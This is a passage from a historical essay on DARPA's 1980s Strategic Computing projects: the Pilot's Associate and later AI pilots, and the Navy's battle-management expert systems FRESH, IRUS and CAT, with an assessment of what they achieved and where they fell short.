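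The Associate also had trouble recognizing certain maneuvers and predicting where they would leave the aircraft in relation to each other. Many maneuvers begin with a similar turn, so the software risks advising the pilot too late if it waits to tell them apart, or planning against an attack that is not happening if it guesses early. Modeling its own pilot involved the same kind of guesswork, because two good pilots may respond differently to the same threat, and one pilot may change his mind halfway through.

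Checking the software was difficult because the expert systems affected one another. Twenty true-or-false facts have just over a million possible combinations (2²⁰), and the order in which the facts arrive can matter too, so engineers can test only a small fraction of the situations a full system could face. Geddes describes how Lockheed's team made testing part of the design process from the start, checking individual programs and subsystems as well as the complete system. This was a sensible way to find errors, but it could not show that the system was safe in untested situations, and even occasional bad advice can be dangerous if the pilot has learned to trust the system.

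### Was finding the gaps enough?

Banks and Lizza presented the missing technology as a result "in accordance with the program goal to provide a pull on the technology base". They had an interest in that reading because they ran the project for the Air Force, but the goal did come from the 1983 plan. According to another paper, *The Pilot's Associate*, one of the program's objectives was to give Strategic Computing's basic technologies an application to work in. The loosely written contract also allowed for discovery.

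By that standard the project did fairly well. Its engineers tried to build a complete system, found out which parts were missing and produced at least one useful new method. The gaps they found were more specific than the problems the Defense Science Board had warned about in 1984. Testing a single expert system in a laboratory could not have shown how badly several of them might work together.

But pull works only if researchers have the money to respond. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computer research office in 1987, thought that AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and that more spending would not produce them. DARPA's funding for expert systems research had risen from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988. Schwartz cut it to $3 million by 1990, according to Roland and Shiman. So DARPA was cutting funding for expert systems research just as the Associate's builders were discovering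 what they needed from it.

The defense is also weaker when the project is judged against the rest of the 1983 plan, which promised major military gains and a handover to the armed services. Roland and Shiman conclude that the project delivered some useful components, but that DARPA canceled it "short of becoming R2D2", the robot copilot in *Star Wars*. DARPA had presented a reasonable research project as future equipment.

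### Later assistants and AI pilots

The Army supported a successor for helicopters, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which eventually flew. In *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*, Robertson presented Boeing's work on the flight demonstration to a conference of helicopter engineers. More recently, Northrop Grumman set out to develop an assistant for Army Black Hawk pilots. According to Aerospace Testing International's *Northrop Grumman to develop AI assistant for helicopter pilots*, it would warn them of obstacles and enemy radar through an augmented-reality headset. The goal is close to DARPA's in 1983, although helicopters maneuver less violently than fighters.

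Other projects have gone further and let the machine fly. FlightGlobal's *Aurora Flight Sciences unveils robotic pilot assistant* describes a DARPA-funded robot that moved the controls of a Cessna Caravan in October 2016, while a human pilot supervised from the right-hand seat. In September 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person.

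The software in the X-62A chose its own maneuvers instead of advising a pilot, so it did not have to infer what the person in the cockpit intended, decide when to interrupt him or explain a recommendation in the middle of a turn. Its success is strong evidence that computers can now handle the rapidly changing geometry of air combat, which the Associate could not, but much weaker evidence that they can understand a pilot well enough to help him.

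## Naval battle management at Pearl Harbor and at sea

Battle management means keeping track of friendly and enemy forces, predicting what might happen to them and preparing plans. The naval project was the least physically demanding of the three applications because its software did not have to steer a vehicle or fit into a cockpit. Officers ashore also usually had time to check its advice before acting on it.

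DARPA's planners wrote in 1983 that existing command systems supplied data but did not help a commander think of options or choose between them. They described a system for a carrier battle group, meaning an aircraft carrier and its escorts, that would:

- display enemy and friendly forces, the weather and the current strike plan
- suggest what the enemy intended, rank the possibilities by likelihood and give reasons
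- propose courses of action and run a very fast simulation of each
- compare the outcomes by the protection of friendly forces, the damage to the enemy and the rules of engagement
- write and distribute the operation plan once the commander had chosen, then compare events with the simulation
- revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting

The planners estimated that this would take about 20,000 rules, ten times the average for an expert system of the time. It would also need 10 billion instructions a second, the same as the lowest estimate for the ALV's vision system. Understanding English would take about a tenth of that.

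DARPA soon divided the work between the Fleet Command Center Battle Management Program (FCCBMP), which served the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, and the Combat Action Team (CAT), which went aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. A later Army project, AirLand Battle Management, was meant to cut the time a corps staff needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. The Army, which had shown little interest in the ALV, agreed to share the cost of this project.

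### A test bed beside the command center

Al Brandenstein, who managed the naval work for DARPA, wanted Navy staff to run the test bed. The Navy put it in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Roland and Shiman explain that the Navy isolated the room so that a mistake there could not affect real operations. Experienced officers and technicians tried each prototype under working conditions and told the developers what to change.

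Contractors installed the computers in 1985, and the test bed was running by March 1986. The plan called for five cooperating expert systems:

| System | Intended job | Position in late 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Monitor ships and help assign them to tasks | In use |
| CASES | Assess the capabilities a plan required | Begun in August 1987, nearly a year late |
| CAMPSIM | Simulate a campaign | Due to begin in 1988 |
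| OPGEN | Draft operation plans | Due to begin in 1988 |
| STRATUS | Develop and compare strategies | Due to begin in 1988 |

Roland and Shiman think budget problems probably delayed CASES. The project also did the easier job first. The Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH) dealt mostly with the Navy's own ships, about which the Navy had records. The later systems would have to predict how a campaign might go, which depends on an enemy whose records the Navy would not have.

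### How FRESH worked

FRESH cost about $10 million. Texas Instruments and BTG built it, and a Texas Instruments specialist collected its rules from Pacific Fleet officers. The developers started with small questions, such as whether one ship could replace another, and delivered new software every 45 to 90 days.

Sherwood (1988), in *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*, describes the system in detail. Nicholas Sherwood was a Navy supply officer who visited Pearl Harbor for his master's thesis. He lists these main sources of data:

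- **In real time:** positions of American ships, and of Soviet, Chinese and other foreign forces
- **Every six hours:** each ship's position and combat readiness rating
- **Twice a week, on tape:** the weapons aboard each ship and its schedule for the quarter
- **Every three to five months, on tape:** the equipment installed on each ship
- **By keyboard, as reports arrived:** breakdowns and planned movements

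The staff set a threshold for each ship's main missions. If a report of a breakdown or a poor readiness rating crossed the threshold, FRESH raised an alert. It also produced a daily list of ships that were marginally ready or not ready for combat, and officers used the list at their staff meetings.

One of the practice cases in Sherwood's thesis concerns the cruiser USS *Worden*, which is about to leave Pearl Harbor to pass through the Sea of Japan. The mission requires a sonar and two kinds of radar, and the ship's air-search radar has just failed. The staff could handle the problem like this:

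1. Someone types in *Worden*'s report of the breakdown. The failure lowers the ship's rating for anti-aircraft warfare, so FRESH raises an alert.
2. An officer asks how long the repair will take. If *Worden* will be ready in time, nobody needs to find a replacement.
3. If not, the officer asks which other cruisers at Pearl Harbor have the same radar. FRESH searches its records of positions and equipment.
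4. The officer looks at the schedules of two candidates, USS *Halsey* and USS *Fox*, and checks the condition of *Halsey*'s radar and how much fuel it has left.
5. FRESH ranks the possible replacements by how well they could do the job and explains the ranking. It can also show which operations a replacement would miss, and the time and fuel it would need to get there.

The practice case does not give the answers, so suppose that both ships have working radars but *Halsey* finished a six-month deployment only four months ago. Navy policy limited deployments to six months and called for twice as long near home before the next one, so *Halsey* should stay for another eight months. If *Fox* has been back for over a year, that counts in its favor when FRESH compares the ships, even if *Fox* would miss an exercise. The officer can also ask FRESH what would happen if *Halsey* went anyway. FRESH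 answered such questions without changing the real records.

Sherwood thought FRESH did best on these "what if" questions. The Atlantic Fleet's staff had a computer that showed where ships were, but they relied on memory and paper records to work out what each ship could do. Replacing a ship could take several people a full working day or longer. The staff rarely tried hypothetical cases, because each one took so much work.

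### Fifteen hours to ninety minutes

The most quoted result is that by 1987 FRESH did in 90 minutes what usually took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours. Roland and Shiman give the figure but don't say what the tasks were or who timed them. The Good Science Project repeats it as evidence that the DARPA project was a clear success.

A saving of that size is plausible, since Sherwood watched the staff deal in minutes with breakdowns that had previously taken several hours. But he did not set out to measure how effective FRESH was, and its faster answers were useful only if they were correct.

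The data were unreliable. The equipment records for each class came from its lead ship, so every *Spruance*-class destroyer was listed with the same equipment as USS *Spruance*. The Navy office that kept the master equipment file estimated that, within five years of the start of construction, later ships shared at most half of the lead ship's equipment. FRESH could therefore recommend a replacement for a radar that a ship did not have. The database also had duplicate entries and blank fields. When an answer was wrong, the developers often could not tell whether the data or the program was at fault, which almost doubled the time they needed to fix it.

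The daily alerts had a simpler fault. They showed that a ship had a poor rating but not why, and the cause might be a major breakdown or just a lack of training in one area. Officers had to query FRESH further to find out whether the problem was serious.

FRESH was also weak at long-range scheduling, one of its main purposes. The Navy wanted it to produce five-year schedules from which the staff could prepare each quarter's plan. Instead, the staff spent weeks or months preparing the quarterly plans by hand, and FRESH used them to build the five-year schedules. It scheduled each group of ships around the maintenance of the largest one, usually a carrier, although the destroyers sailing with it needed maintenance at different times.

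Roland and Shiman report that the Navy was routinely using FRESH by 1987 to monitor the readiness of its ships, whereas Sherwood wrote in March 1988 that FRESH's operational uses were still "very limited". Both accounts can be true, because the staff used the alerts every day, but these were a small part of what FRESH was supposed to do.

### IRUS and questions in English

Pacific Fleet commanders did not normally use the headquarters computers themselves. Two operators were on duty around the clock to look things up for them. DARPA hoped to remove this step with IRUS, a program from the research company BBN that turned English questions into database commands.

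*Out of the Laboratory*, by Weischedel, Walker and colleagues, gives the example of asking IRUS how many times the carrier *Eisenhower* was rated C3, or marginally ready, in the last 12 months. IRUS first analyzed the grammar of a question, then translated its meaning into a logical formula, identified what words such as "it" referred to, and converted the formula into database commands. It also had to handle Navy terms such as "blue forces", which means American forces.

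The question about *Eisenhower* showed that the original program had no good way to treat events as things it could count. BBN replaced the part that represented knowledge with a more general system, and its researchers then found unplanned uses for it. This is a small but clear example of the technology pull DARPA wanted.

Users typed their questions to IRUS. BBN's researchers discuss what "a navy user types", and Weischedel, Scha and colleagues report in *Research and Development in Natural Language Processing at BBN Laboratories* that IRUS could correct typing errors. The Good Science Project instead describes IRUS as speech recognition, with a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words and an accuracy above 90 percent. BBN did separate work on speech, which may explain the confusion. The 1983 plan had also called for speech recognition, so a typed system met only part of the target.

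The Navy received IRUS in April 1986, when it covered only a small part of the available data. By the demonstration that August, it recognized about 5,000 words, including names and naval terms, but it still failed on some sentences that joined several ideas with "and" or left words out. Sherwood's 1988 account of FRESH describes a different tool for entering English-like commands, called Natural Language Menu. The August demonstration is therefore evidence that IRUS worked, but weaker evidence that officers came to depend on it.

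### CAT aboard the *Carl Vinson*

The shipboard project grew out of ZOG, a program that psychologists and computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University began in 1972. ZOG stored information in screen-sized pages, each with a menu of links to other pages, rather like a small website. The first version was too slow because the terminals of the time printed output on paper, and the researchers put it aside until faster screens arrived.

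In 1980 Captain Richard Martin, who was about to take command of the *Carl Vinson*, visited the university looking for useful computer technology. According to McMican and Richards's *Shipboard Non-Tactical Computer Systems of the U.S. Navy* (1985), the Navy installed ZOG on the ship the next year, on 28 linked minicomputers. The crew first used it mostly for administrative tasks, such as writing the ship's regulations and training people to maintain the weapons elevators. An expert system called AIRPLAN used ZOG's database to help the air operations officer keep track of aircraft.

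CAT moved this work closer to combat. It was meant to alert officers to threats, and it included a way to collect new rules from those officers. The Navy began testing it on the *Carl Vinson* in early 1986 and, after fleet exercises in May, decided it was useful. An improved version arrived in August, and the ship took it on a six-month tour of the western Pacific.

Roland and Shiman report that CAT showed promise but could not run in real time. This mattered far more at sea than it would have at Pearl Harbor, because a warning about an approaching aircraft may be worthless after a few minutes, while a staff officer choosing a replacement cruiser can wait 90 minutes for an answer.

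Secrecy made CAT harder to improve. Many of the facts it needed were classified, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers neither had nor wanted security clearances. They guessed what kind of information the Navy would use and tested the program with invented data. Twice a year they sent a new version to the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, where Navy staff added the real information. The staff removed it before returning the program, so the researchers could not see how CAT had used it.

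The Good Science Project considers this a minor drawback given how good the project's researchers were, and the Navy reduced the problem by sending its own people to Pittsburgh for long stays. But researchers who saw only invented records could not notice errors in FRESH's real ones, such as a destroyer listed with the wrong radar, and this kind of error caused the most trouble at Pearl Harbor.

### How far the success went

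The Good Science Project calls the naval work more of a "clear-cut win" than the Pilot's Associate, which is true of how the project developed software. The Navy helped pay for the project, gave it a permanent place to work and used early versions while the developers were still changing them. A disappointing version also mattered less than a failed public run of the ALV would have, because the next version would arrive within three months.

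The Atlantic Fleet's staff were also eager to have FRESH. They were so busy with manual scheduling that they had little time to help Sherwood with his research. They wanted the system to cover NATO allies' ships as well and to show the Mediterranean in more detail. Sherwood estimated that these and other changes would take at least nine months and 27 person-months of work. He recommended transferring FRESH to the fleet but warned that Congress might not pay for it.

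The project fell well short of the 1983 plan. Two years after the test bed opened, FRESH was the only one of the five expert systems in use. It could find a substitute for a damaged cruiser, but it did not infer what an enemy intended, simulate a battle or write an operation plan.

The strongest official criticism came in February 1991 from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government spending for Congress. GAO's *Navy Command and Control* (1991) examined how well the Navy merged data from different sources into one picture of the sea. GAO found that commands had acquired many prototypes to fill gaps left by two delayed systems. Some duplicated each other, and the prototypes, individually or together, did not meet the Navy's stated needs or its rules for documentation, testing, training and support.

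The list of 14 prototypes includes FRESH and the Fleet Command Center project, so the criticism covers them, but it does not name CAT. Part of the criticism is a little unfair to FRESH, which was meant to manage ships rather than combine sensor reports, and GAO did not assess each prototype separately. The complaint about testing is fairer, because FRESH's developers had told Sherwood that they could hardly test any part of it fully.

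FRESH's place on the list also suggests that it lasted for more than four years after the Navy first installed it, far longer than a demonstration needed. But the way it began helps to explain GAO's complaint. The developers had made FRESH useful at Pearl Harbor quickly by changing it rapidly and working closely with a few officers. They had put less effort into the manuals, training and stable version that other people would need to support it across the Navy.
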